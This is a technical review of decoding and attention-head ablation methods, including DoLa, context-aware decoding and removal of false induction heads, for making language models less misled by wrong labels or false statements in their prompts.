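The next table applies DoLa's score to two cases with invented probabilities. In both, the last layer prefers the wrong answer.

| Case | Answer | Early layer | Last layer | DoLa score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Washington State | Olympia (right) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Capital of Washington State | Seattle (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
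| Review after false demonstrations | Correct label | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Review after false demonstrations | False label | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

DoLa corrects the capital because the probability of "Olympia" rose between the two layers. In the film review, the false label's probability rose instead. Its log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the correct label's, are 0.41 at the last layer. At the early layer they are −0.41, so early exit would have picked the correct label. DoLa subtracts the early layer's log-odds from the last layer's, which doubles the figure to 0.81 and raises the false label's probability from 60% to 69%.

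DoLa could also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the false demonstrations only lower the correct label's probability from 0.7 in the early layer to 0.6 in the last. Ordinary decoding still gives the right answer, but the correct label's log-odds under DoLa are 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, so DoLa chooses the false label.

All of this is derived from the formula rather than from experiments. Chuang and colleagues did not test DoLa on false demonstrations, and no later study is known to have done so. The derivation relies on DoLa favouring tokens whose probability increases from the early layer to the late one. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025), which adapts DoLa to another type of model, describes the method in the same way. After false demonstrations, the tokens that gain probability include the copied label, since Halawi and colleagues traced much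 of the harm in GPT-J to the late attention heads.

DoLa hurts the correct label when the early layer favours it, and helps when the early layer favours the false one. When the prompt is misleading, earlier layers do seem to favour the correct label more often, on average, than the last layer does. The results of Halawi and colleagues support this, and *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that early exit beat the full model on harmful contexts in most of its datasets. But middle layers can also lean towards one label whatever the input. If a layer leans towards "positive" on every review, DoLa subtracts that lean, a crude form of calibration that could help with the negative reviews. DoLa could therefore do less badly in a real test than the example suggests, at least in raw accuracy.

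Reversing the contrast would mean moving the final prediction towards the early one:

$$\log p_L + \beta\,(\log p_M - \log p_L)$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary model, and with $\beta = 1$ it is early exit from layer $M$. A value above 1 penalises what the late layers added. In the film example, the two labels tie at $\beta = 0.5$, and the correct one wins at any higher value. A reversed contrast would also make "Olympia" less likely, though, and that is the kind of answer DoLa was designed to promote.

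DoLa's rule for choosing $M$ may not suit the reversed version either. It picks the layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. A layer can differ because it favors the correct label, which is what early exit needs, or because it is too early to give label words much probability. Considering only the label words would remove some of the noise, but their relative probabilities in a very early layer may still be uninformative.

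### Recent tests of layer contrast

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, kept DoLa's score but chose the early layer using one of three rules based on attention weights averaged over all heads. Attention-JSD picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's. The second rule picks the layer with the most widely spread attention, and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

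On TruthfulQA, plain DoLa raised MC1 by 1.6 to 9.3 points across ten models, a better result than in the original tests. The new rules added little to MC1, and DoLa had the highest score or tied for it on seven of the ten models. LLaMA-33B answered 67 questions correctly only with DoLa and 58 only with Attention-JSD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new rules produced some larger gains on the measures that count several true answers. On MC3, for example, choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 with DoLa to 36.5.

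Results on FACTOR were more mixed. On the news passages, Gemma-2-2B fell from 67.7% to 46.5% with DoLa and also scored below its baseline with all three attention rules. On the Wikipedia passages, LLaMA-65B lost 1 to 2 points with every rule Sakai and colleagues used. A contrast that helps on one benchmark can therefore greatly lower scores on another, even when both are about facts.

Their analysis also found that with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, DoLa subtracted layer 16 of 32 more than 80% of the time, the shallowest layer it was allowed to use. Halawi and colleagues' early exit worked at a similar depth, after layer 19 of the similar Llama-2-7B. If the two models behave alike, DoLa with this setting would subtract roughly the prediction that early exit relies on for the right answer.

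In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested layer contrast on confident factual errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens the model gives an average probability of at least 95%. Their version subtracts a fraction of an earlier layer's logits from the final layer's logits. They tried 24 configurations on 200 such errors and 200 correct answers, using Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They accepted only configurations that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, and the best of these gained just 2 to 4 correct answers net.

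Stronger settings fixed more errors but also made more correct answers wrong. In Mistral-7B, subtracting half of layer 20's normalised logits fixed 22 errors and made 16 correct answers wrong. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting a fifth of the second-to-last layer's raw logits made all but 2 of the 200 correct answers wrong. DoLa did somewhat better in a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, where it removed 27 of 324 confident errors and kept 97.1% of the correct answers.

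Huang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the small gains. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the model settled on its final token at layer 28.4 on average when it was confidently wrong and at layer 27.3 when it was confidently right. If true and false answers both emerge late, a method that favours late-rising tokens can't easily distinguish them. The right answer was also often far from the top prediction. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, its first token had a median rank of 42 among Mistral-7B's predictions.

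When a model copies a wrong label from its prompt, it often has the right answer available, which may not be true when it gets an obscure fact wrong. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence about whether a reversed contrast could help after false demonstrations. They do show that a contrast strong enough to change many wrong answers can also change many right ones.

Layer contrast has had trouble with reasoning as well. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoLa on five models given worked examples followed by mathematical problems. On three English benchmarks, DoLa lowered LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy from 44.6% to 41.3% and DeepSeek-7B's from 17.1% to 10.6%. The other three models gained at most 1.3 points. On a version of the problems in 11 languages, average accuracy changed by less than a point for four of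 the models and fell by 4.5 points for DeepSeek-7B. Logit lens readings suggest why DoLa didn't help in other languages. Mistral-7B's early layers mostly predicted English tokens even while the model was writing Chinese, so the contrast was partly between languages.

Zhu and colleagues got better results by subtracting the prediction of a run that skipped a block of lower layers, about an eighth of the model. This raised the English average in all five models, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. It might also treat copied labels differently, because the run that skips layers still has its late attention heads. If those heads copied the false label equally strongly in both runs, the subtraction would cancel much of the error. But the late heads depend on what the lower layers compute, so skipping some of those layers could just as well stop the copying, so that the error again appears only in $z^+$. None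 of these three groups tested false demonstrations or a reversed contrast.

### Subtracting the answer without the context

With prompts, the contrast is between two runs of the same model. Context-aware decoding compares a run that includes some context, such as a news article, with a run that has only the question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for cases where the model ignores what the user supplied. Given a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that it had won two. Their remedy is to subtract the answer that the model would give without the text:

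$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}\right]$$

This works well if the text is right. On Natural Questions, where each question comes with a supporting document, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. A second test, NQ-Swap, replaces the correct name in the document with a random one and counts an answer as correct if the model repeats the replacement. There the score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. This is a success by the standard Shi and colleagues were using, which was faithfulness to the document. But it also means the model repeated a planted error almost four times as often, which is a problem for someone who wants it to resist false statements in its prompt.

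The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations as to the documents in NQ-Swap. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 zero-shot and 0.4 after false demonstrations. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$, the value Shi and colleagues used for conflicts between the context and the model's knowledge, lowers the 0.4 to about 0.05.

*AdaCAD* (2024) replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with one that grows with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the context. This avoids needless changes when the predictions agree. If the context is wrong, however, the method strengthens the context's influence most where the context has misled the model most, because the two predictions differ most there.

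### Subtracting the answer after wrong demonstrations

In-context contrastive decoding is meant specifically for demonstrations. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, wanted models to pay more attention to how the examples pair inputs with labels. They ran each question twice, once after the original demonstrations and once after a set of deliberately mismatched ones, and used

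$$\text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z - z^-)\right)$$

where $z^-$ comes from the mismatched set. To build that set, they kept each demonstration's label and replaced its input with one from another class. A "Positive" label might end up next to a review that the data lists as negative. With 16 demonstrations and $\alpha = 1$, average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose in all six base models, by between 1.6 and 3.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B went from 77.6% to 79.4%.

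Peng and colleagues also tried subtracting the zero-shot prediction, as in context-aware decoding, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 77.6% to 73.0%. The subtraction probably removed some of the model's own knowledge, which was helping on tasks such as sentiment. Amplified false labels did not cause the loss, because the demonstrations in this test were correct.

The gains all come from correct demonstrations. If the labels are permuted, the procedure for building mismatched pairs can produce correct ones. In a two-class task, for example, hostile reviews would be labelled "Positive" and favourable ones "Negative". To mismatch a favourable review labelled "Negative", the procedure keeps the label and replaces the review with one labelled "Positive". That review is hostile, so the new pair is correct. Every example in the "wrong" set would therefore be right, and the method would subtract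 the better prediction from the worse one. With four classes whose labels are each shifted by one, about a third of the new pairs would be right, compared with none of the originals.

Reversing the sign would help in that situation but do harm in the usual one, where the mismatched set is wrong. Averaging $z$ and $z^-$ would be less risky. With two classes, one set of demonstrations is right and the other is wrong, so the average is roughly the same whichever set the user supplied. In theory, this would remove most of the accuracy gap while keeping what the examples show about the format. It would also lose most of the benefit of correct labels, and Peng and colleagues did not test it.

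### Moving back towards the zero-shot answer

Reversing context-aware decoding means giving the zero-shot prediction a positive weight instead of subtracting it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put both directions into one formula:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{\text{without}}(y)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{with}}(y)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model ignores the context, and at $\tau = 1$ it answers as usual. Values in between mix the two predictions. Context-aware decoding uses $\tau = 1 + \alpha$, which is always above 1. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) uses an equivalent formula that starts from the prediction without the context and adds the context's effect, scaled by a weight.

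The log-odds between any two answers are linear in $\tau$. In the example where the correct label has a probability of 0.9 zero-shot and 0.4 after false demonstrations, its log-odds cross zero at $\tau \approx 0.84$, so giving the zero-shot prediction a weight of about 16% is enough to restore the right answer. At $\tau = 0.5$, the correct label has a probability of 0.71.

But the same mixing also weakens the influence of a correct context. If the context is right and the model's own answer is wrong, $\tau$ has to be high enough for the context to override that answer, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that no fixed value handles both cases well. Their method therefore compares the predictions with and without the context at every token. If the highest probability with the context exceeds the highest without it, the method strengthens the context's influence. Otherwise, it moves back towards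 the zero-shot answer. The size of the step depends on how far apart the two predictions are.

The test used factual questions about people, places and scientific terms. Each model was given questions that it reliably answered correctly without help, along with a passage containing a wrong answer. Existing contrastive methods got an exact match on less than 6% of these questions, while the new method got 16% to 33% across four model families, with no loss when the passage was right. This is a large improvement, but deleting the passage would have fixed nearly all the errors, since the models could already answer these questions without it.

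Confidence may be an even less reliable signal with demonstrations. Several examples that end in "Positive" or "Negative" teach the model to answer with those words, so they can concentrate probability on them even if every label is wrong. With a zero-shot prompt, the model often spreads probability over other ways to begin an answer. Comparing the highest probability under each prompt could then favour the demonstrations because of their format. Comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels, rescaled to sum to one, would avoid part of this problem.

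The possible gain depends on how accurate the zero-shot answer is. In Krishna Kumar's tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified film reviews far better zero-shot than after demonstrations with permuted labels, so moving back toward the zero-shot prediction could recover a lot of accuracy. On QQP question pairs, it did far worse zero-shot than after the permuted labels, so moving back would probably lower its accuracy even though every demonstration was wrong. In Operator Induction, the zero-shot prediction is close to a guess, and giving it more weight would reduce the influence of the correct sums as well as the error.

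## Removing the attention heads that copy wrong labels

Taking GPT-J's answer from layer 16 disables 192 of its 448 attention heads, along with every MLP above that layer. Perhaps only a few of those heads carry the wrong labels to the answer, in which case one could remove just those and let the rest of the model run. Researchers call this ablation. They replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average, and measure what changes.

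### What makes a false induction head

Halawi and colleagues define a false induction head as an attention head with three properties. It attends mainly to the labels of earlier demonstrations rather than their inputs (label-attending), it attends more to the labels of demonstrations whose inputs belong to the same class as the question (class-sensitive), and it raises the probability of the labels it attends to (label-promoting).

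The prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together. For a head $h$, a question $x$, demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and $K$ possible labels, it is

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

Here $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the head's attention to label $y_i$ when the model is about to answer the question. The first sum covers demonstrations whose inputs truly belong to the question's class, regardless of their labels, and the second covers the rest.

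Halawi and colleagues computed the scores on a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model sorts objects into plants/vegetables, sports, and animals. The table shows a prompt of that kind with permuted labels, followed by the question "carrot:". The attention weights in the table are invented.

| Demonstration | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato: sport | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
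| hockey: animal | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| horse: plant/vegetable | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| garlic: sport | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| tennis: animal | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| rabbit: plant/vegetable | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Prefix-matching score | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Head A gives 0.65 of its attention to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic" and 0.20 to the other four, so its score is 0.65 − 0.20/2 = 0.55. Head B attends to labels regardless of class, and dividing by $K-1$ makes its score exactly zero. Head C might attend to the words "tomato" and "garlic" themselves. It would then be sensitive to class, but it also scores zero because it doesn't attend to any labels.

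The usual test for induction heads counts only matches between identical tokens. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes showing the model the same sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice. A head's score is how much it attends from each token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first. A false induction head has to connect different items, such as a carrot and a tomato, so a head could do well on one test and badly on the other.

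In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, prefix-matching scores stay low in the early layers and rise around the critical layer, where the accuracy gap begins. This is roughly where one would expect heads with high scores, since a head can match inputs by class only after earlier layers have computed the classes.

### Removing five heads from GPT-J

Halawi and colleagues set the values of the five highest-scoring GPT-J heads, about 1% of the total, to zero and retested the model on the 14 classification datasets. They then repeated the test with five random heads. Removing the high-scoring heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average, while accuracy after correct labels fell by 1.26 points. Removing random heads barely improved accuracy after permuted labels and sometimes widened the gap.

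The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy dataset, so they had not fitted their choice to the datasets they tested. Removing these heads narrowed GPT-J's average gap almost as much as removing all 192 late heads, which narrowed it by 40%.

The results are weaker for other kinds of wrong label. The last column of the table below is an estimate, calculated by applying the average reduction to GPT-J's gap at 40 demonstrations and then adjusting for the accuracy lost when the demonstrations have correct labels.

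| Labels in the prompt | Gap in the full model | Average reduction of the gap | Change after correct labels | Estimated change after wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 28 points | 39% | −1.26 points | +9.7 points |
| Random | 15 points | 31% | −1.58 points | +3.1 points |
| Half-correct | 12 points | 15% | −2.36 points | −0.5 points |

With permuted labels, the gap narrows almost entirely because answers improve after wrong demonstrations. With half-correct labels, it could narrow entirely because answers get worse after correct ones. These estimates are rough because averaging percentages gives a dataset with a tiny gap as much weight as one with a large gap. Still, 15% of a 12-point gap is less than two points, which leaves little room for a real gain.

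Results also vary widely between datasets. These are the reductions in the gap for half-correct labels, in per cent, where a negative number means that the gap grew:

| Dataset | Five false induction heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Poem Sentiment | 66.4 | 17.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 46.6 | 9.1 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 7.7 | −38.5 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | −5.2 | 7.3 |
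| SICK (inference) | −19.7 | −11.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 15.1 | −16.5 |

Some of this is noise from dividing by small gaps. On MRPC with random labels, removing the five heads cut the gap by 116%, but removing five random heads also cut it by 47%, which suggests the original gap was small. Results on the news and topic datasets are more consistent. With permuted labels, the gap shrank by 32% on both AG News and DBpedia, and accuracy with correctly labelled examples rose by about two points on each.

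The random control heads were drawn from the whole model, while the high-scoring heads are mostly in the later layers, so part of the difference might reflect depth. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) controls for this in a similar test by removing equal numbers of random heads and induction heads from each layer.

On the Unnatural dataset, Halawi and colleagues removed up to 75 heads, a sixth of the model's total, and found that removing more helped further. They also used this dataset to choose the heads, so it is the most favourable test. By contrast, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three ordinary induction heads helped on tasks with repeated surface patterns, but the benefit faded as the number rose towards ten, and Llama-3.1-8B broke down easily.

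### Whether the heads promote the wrong label

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what it does with the information from them. To test for label promotion, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. They then subtracted the change in the correct label's logit from the change in the permuted label's logit.

The five heads averaged 6.5 on this measure. A hundred random sets of five heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The five heads write the wrong label into the residual stream, at least on the Unnatural dataset, where the researchers ran the test.

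The size of the number is harder to interpret. A change of 6.5 logits in the model's output would multiply the odds of the wrong label by about 665. But a single head's output is usually small compared with the whole residual stream, and LayerNorm scales a small vector up to a standard size. If the researchers normalised each head's output separately, as their description suggests, 6.5 shows that the heads point strongly towards the wrong label but is weak evidence of how far they move the final prediction. The ablation is better evidence of that.

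### Wrong rules as well as wrong labels

Some errors in a prompt follow a rule that the model has to work out, so the prompt may not contain a wrong answer to copy. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for another sum, such as 3+3. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave an answer that was one too high 86% of the time.

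To find the responsible heads, they ran the model on matched prompts with correct and incorrect sums. They took a head's output from the correct run, inserted it into the incorrect one, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the true sum. Replacing the output of a single head, in layer 39 of 42, moved the prediction 27% of the way back. That head attended to the answers in the earlier examples, much as a false induction head attends to labels.

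Ye and colleagues suggest the following sequence. At each "=" sign in the examples, the model's early layers prepare the true sum. When the next token is one higher than that sum, a group of heads records the discrepancy at that token's position. At the final "=" sign, a second group of heads, later in the model, retrieves the discrepancy and adds it to the new answer. Each head in this second group contributes a different part of the "+1". For instance, one promotes the next number up, while another suppresses the original sum.

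Removing six heads of the second group took the model from 86% to 0% on the off-by-one sums and restored standard addition to 100%. Removing six random heads made little difference. The repair was far more complete than the one in GPT-J, but this result comes from a single narrow task, with 100 test cases and small numbers. Ye and colleagues also chose the heads by their causal effect on that same task, while Halawi and colleagues chose theirs from attention patterns on a different task. When Ye and colleagues removed the same six heads in a multiple-choice task whose answers were all shifted by one letter, accuracy on the original answers rose, but the model still gave some shifted answers.

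### One wrong example among several correct ones

The false induction score assumes that the model can classify the inputs and that the demonstrations share a consistent error. Neither assumption holds in Jiao and colleagues' tasks, where the model must learn an unknown operator or an invented word from several correct examples and one wrong one. They understand the failure as having two stages, and they looked for one kind of head for each stage.

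Vulnerability heads let the wrong example in. They pay a lot of attention to one position in the list of demonstrations, and their output changes a lot when the example in that position is wrong. The score for a head at position $p$ is a product:

$$V^{(p)} = A^{(p)} \times S^{(p)}, \qquad S^{(p)} = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

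$A^{(p)}$ is the head's average attention to the tokens of that demonstration, $o$ is its output just before the answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Jiao and colleagues combined the two factors because they were only weakly correlated across heads. In Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring heads are mostly in the early and middle layers.

Susceptible heads are mostly in the late layers. A head's susceptibility score is the drop in its preference for the right answer when an example is wrong. Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the logit of "plus" and 0.2 to the logit of "minus" when every example is an addition, so its preference for the right operator is 0.7. If one example is changed to a subtraction and the head now adds 0.5 to "plus" and 0.6 to "minus", its preference falls to −0.1, and its susceptibility score is 0.8.

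They removed the top 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind and measured the relative change in performance on Operator Induction with one corrupted example, in per cent:

| Model | Heads removed | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Vulnerability | 1.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Susceptible | 10.3 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Vulnerability | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
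| Qwen3-4B | Susceptible | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random | −0.4 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Vulnerability | 0.0 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Susceptible | 0.9 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | −0.7 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vulnerability | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Susceptible | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | −0.9 | −2.6 | −4.9 |

The largest gain among the 24 combinations is 11.1%, from removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B. The gains are relative, so this one would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. Removing five vulnerability heads from the same model produced no gain. Most of these values have uncertainties of about 1.5 points, so many of the smaller gains are hard to tell from zero.

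Qwen3-4B gained less than 2% whichever heads were removed. It may have had little room to improve, because it scores 99% to 100% with correct demonstrations and one bad example may lower that by only a few points. Even so, the method helped least on the stronger of the two Qwen models.

The comparison with random heads is more favourable. Removing ten random heads made every model 4% to 5% worse, so both scores pick out heads that the models do better without on these prompts. Someone using the method would care more about the comparison with the intact model, and about performance when all the examples are correct, which the table doesn't show because it covers only prompts with a corrupted example.

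Other measurements are consistent with these results, but the effects are also modest. Removing vulnerability heads reduced the variation between positions in the list by 12% to 23%. It also made the top susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B less susceptible, which fits the idea that the early heads pass the error on to the late ones. One bad example raised the average uncertainty of Qwen3-4B's next-token predictions from 0.095 to 0.116. Removing the top five vulnerability heads undid about 6% of that increase, and removing the top five susceptible heads undid about 20%. Both reductions are small compared with the spread of the measurements.

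### Patching four heads and zeroing others

Liu used a different intervention, activation patching, on Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads each. In the task, every demonstration has the label "cat" and the question describes a dog. Liu copied activations from a balanced prompt into this misleading one, a method also tried on Llama-3.2-1B. If copying a few activations restores the right answer, those activations carry enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

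The misleading labels lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.443 to 0.048. Copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 brought it back to 0.431, while copying MLP outputs did very little. Liu then tested single heads and combined the best ones:

| Heads patched | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

Four of the 128 heads recover most of the loss, but ablation did not help. When Liu set heads to zero, the probability of "dog" stayed close to zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary for the effect, and that they promote labels in general.

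But the two experiments used different sets of heads. Liu chose the heads to zero by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head's output favours "cat" over "dog". The top two were head 5 in layer 10, which is also the best single head for patching, and head 2 in layer 11, which is not among the eight heads in the table. Nobody has shown that zeroing the four successful heads would fail.

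Even when applied to the same heads, patching could succeed where zeroing fails. Zeroing only removes a head's push towards the wrong label, while patching also adds the push towards the right label that the head gives in the balanced prompt. Suppose the rest of the model favours "dog" by 1 logit, and three heads each push 2 logits towards "cat" in the misleading prompt and 2 logits towards "dog" in the balanced one.

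| Change to the misleading run | Lead of "dog" over "cat" |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Zero two heads | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Patch two heads | 1 − 2 + 4 = +3 |
| Zero all three heads | 1 |

Patching two heads is enough to restore the right answer, but no single pair of heads is necessary for the wrong answer, "cat", because the third head is enough to keep it ahead. The 129.8% for eight heads fits this account. Inserting outputs from the balanced run raised the probability of "dog" above its level in that run, which removing a harmful signal would not easily explain.

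Another reason not to treat patched heads as the source of an error is that a clean output in an early head removes the conflict before later heads receive it. Patching then attributes to the early head errors that the later heads would have made. Jiao and colleagues decided against patching for their susceptible heads for this reason. In Pythia-1B, heads in layer 7 recovered 5.2 times as much as heads in other layers on average, and some of that may come from their effect on layers 8 to 16.

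Patching is also not a practical repair, because it needs a second prompt with the same question and better demonstrations, and anyone who had that prompt could just use the model's answer to it.

### Zeros, averages and the normal range of activations

Setting a head's output to zero, which is meant to remove the head's contribution to the task, can also remove a part of the output that is similar for every prompt. Suppose one number in the output is always between 4.5 and 5.5, with the exact value depending on the labels. Later layers developed during training with a value near 5 always present. Setting the number to zero removes the variation of 0.5 that carries the label, but it also removes the 5, so later layers receive an input they have never had to process.

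Halawi and colleagues say this may be one reason their ablation closed only part of the gap, and suggest replacing each output with its average instead. In the example, this would fix the value at 5 and remove only the variation. The same problem might also explain why zeroing damaged Liu's balanced prompts, though losing heads that promote correct labels would damage them too.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head from Pythia-160M in three ways and measured the size of the residual stream on the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's output with zeros made the stream smaller on all of these tokens, compared with 98.8% when they used the head's average output and 90.7% when they used its output from an unrelated text. They recommend against zeroing because it moves the size of the stream furthest from normal.

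A head's average output depends on the prompts used to compute it. Over prompts with many different permutations, a false induction head promotes each label about equally often, so its average should be nearly neutral. In Liu's task the misleading label is always "cat", so the average over those prompts would still promote "cat". Avoiding this would require balanced prompts, but their average would add some evidence for the right answer, as patching does.

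*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses another version, in which the mean replaces a head's attention scores and not its output.

 This presumably makes the head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, so with eight "cat" labels in view it could still copy "cat".

The choice of replacement does not always matter. Ye and colleagues repeated their off-by-one experiment, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, with averages from correct sums, and with outputs from a matched correct prompt. All three gave 0% on the off-by-one sums and 100% on standard addition. The result with zeros is the most informative because zeros contain no evidence from correct examples.

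### Compensation by the rest of the model

Removing a head can also have less effect than its contribution suggests, because other parts of the model change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation, which they call self-repair, for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the next token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

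Researchers have identified two mechanisms that partly make up for the removal of a head. The first is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the rest slightly larger. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of the head's direct effect. The rescaling should matter little for the choice between two labels, though, because multiplying both logits by the same factor almost never changes which one is higher.

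In the second mechanism, neurons in later MLPs partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neurons also stop subtracting. This could limit the benefit of removing a false induction head, since later layers may already have been cancelling part of what it adds to the wrong label's logit.

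Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative possibility, that several heads can perform the same function and a later one performs it when an earlier one has not. Liu suggests that this kind of backup explains why zeroing failed in Pythia-1B. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in that model, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They also remark informally that induction heads, the type most similar to those that copy labels, do not seem to be repaired in this way. Zeroing can fail without any compensation if other heads were already copying the label, as the example with three heads shows.

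In GPT-J, compensation in the late layers is unlikely to explain most of the gap that remained after the five heads were removed. Removing every attention head after layer 16, including any that could compensate, narrowed the average gap by about as much as removing the five did. Most of the remaining effect must therefore reach the final token by layer 16.

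## Rescaling attention and head outputs

Besides setting a head's output to zero, researchers can halve it, double it or subtract a saved copy of it. They can also change the attention weights so that the head takes less information from one part of the prompt. These methods give finer control than zeroing over a head that helps on some prompts and does harm on others. Most of them come from work on a related problem, in which the prompt states a false fact.

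### False statements and false demonstrations

A typical prompt is "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" A model that learned the correct capital in training has two conflicting answers, Paris from memory and Rome from the context.

A method that works on false statements may fail on false demonstrations. A false statement puts the wrong answer in the prompt, attached to the subject of the question, so the model only has to find it and repeat it. When demonstrations have permuted labels, the model has to match the last film review to earlier reviews of the same class before it can copy a wrong label. The model could also answer the question without the false statement, but if it ignores the demonstrations, it loses the format and the list of permitted labels, and in tasks like Operator Induction, all the evidence.

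Repetition strengthens false statements too. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on prompts of this kind. Pythia models of every size preferred the false capital on 85% to 97% of the prompts when the false statement appeared twice in a row. Permuted demonstrations also repeat an error, but with a different input each time.

### Context heads and memory heads

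Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for the attention heads that promote each answer when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, information about the question reaches the last token first. Attention heads in the middle and late layers then pass answers to that token. Context heads promote the answer stated in the prompt, and memory heads promote the answer learned in training.

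Their method, PH3, finds these heads by path patching. To measure how much a head promotes the context's answer, they

1. run the prompt as usual and save every head's output;
2. run it again with "Rome" replaced by a meaningless token, and save the outputs again;
3. run the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from step 1 except the one under test, which gets its output from step 2.

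If $p$ stands for the model's probabilities in the normal run and $p'$ for those in step 3, the head's score is

$$S = \left[p(\text{Rome}) - p(\text{Paris})\right] - \left[p'(\text{Rome}) - p'(\text{Paris})\right]$$

Suppose the model normally gives Rome a probability of 0.60 and Paris 0.30, but gives them 0.45 and 0.40 when the head can't attend to "Rome". Rome's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so the head's score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, which means it promotes the context's answer. A similar procedure gives each head a memory score. To make a model rely on memory, Jin and colleagues set the outputs of the heads with the lowest memory scores to zero, and tuned the number of heads on separate data.

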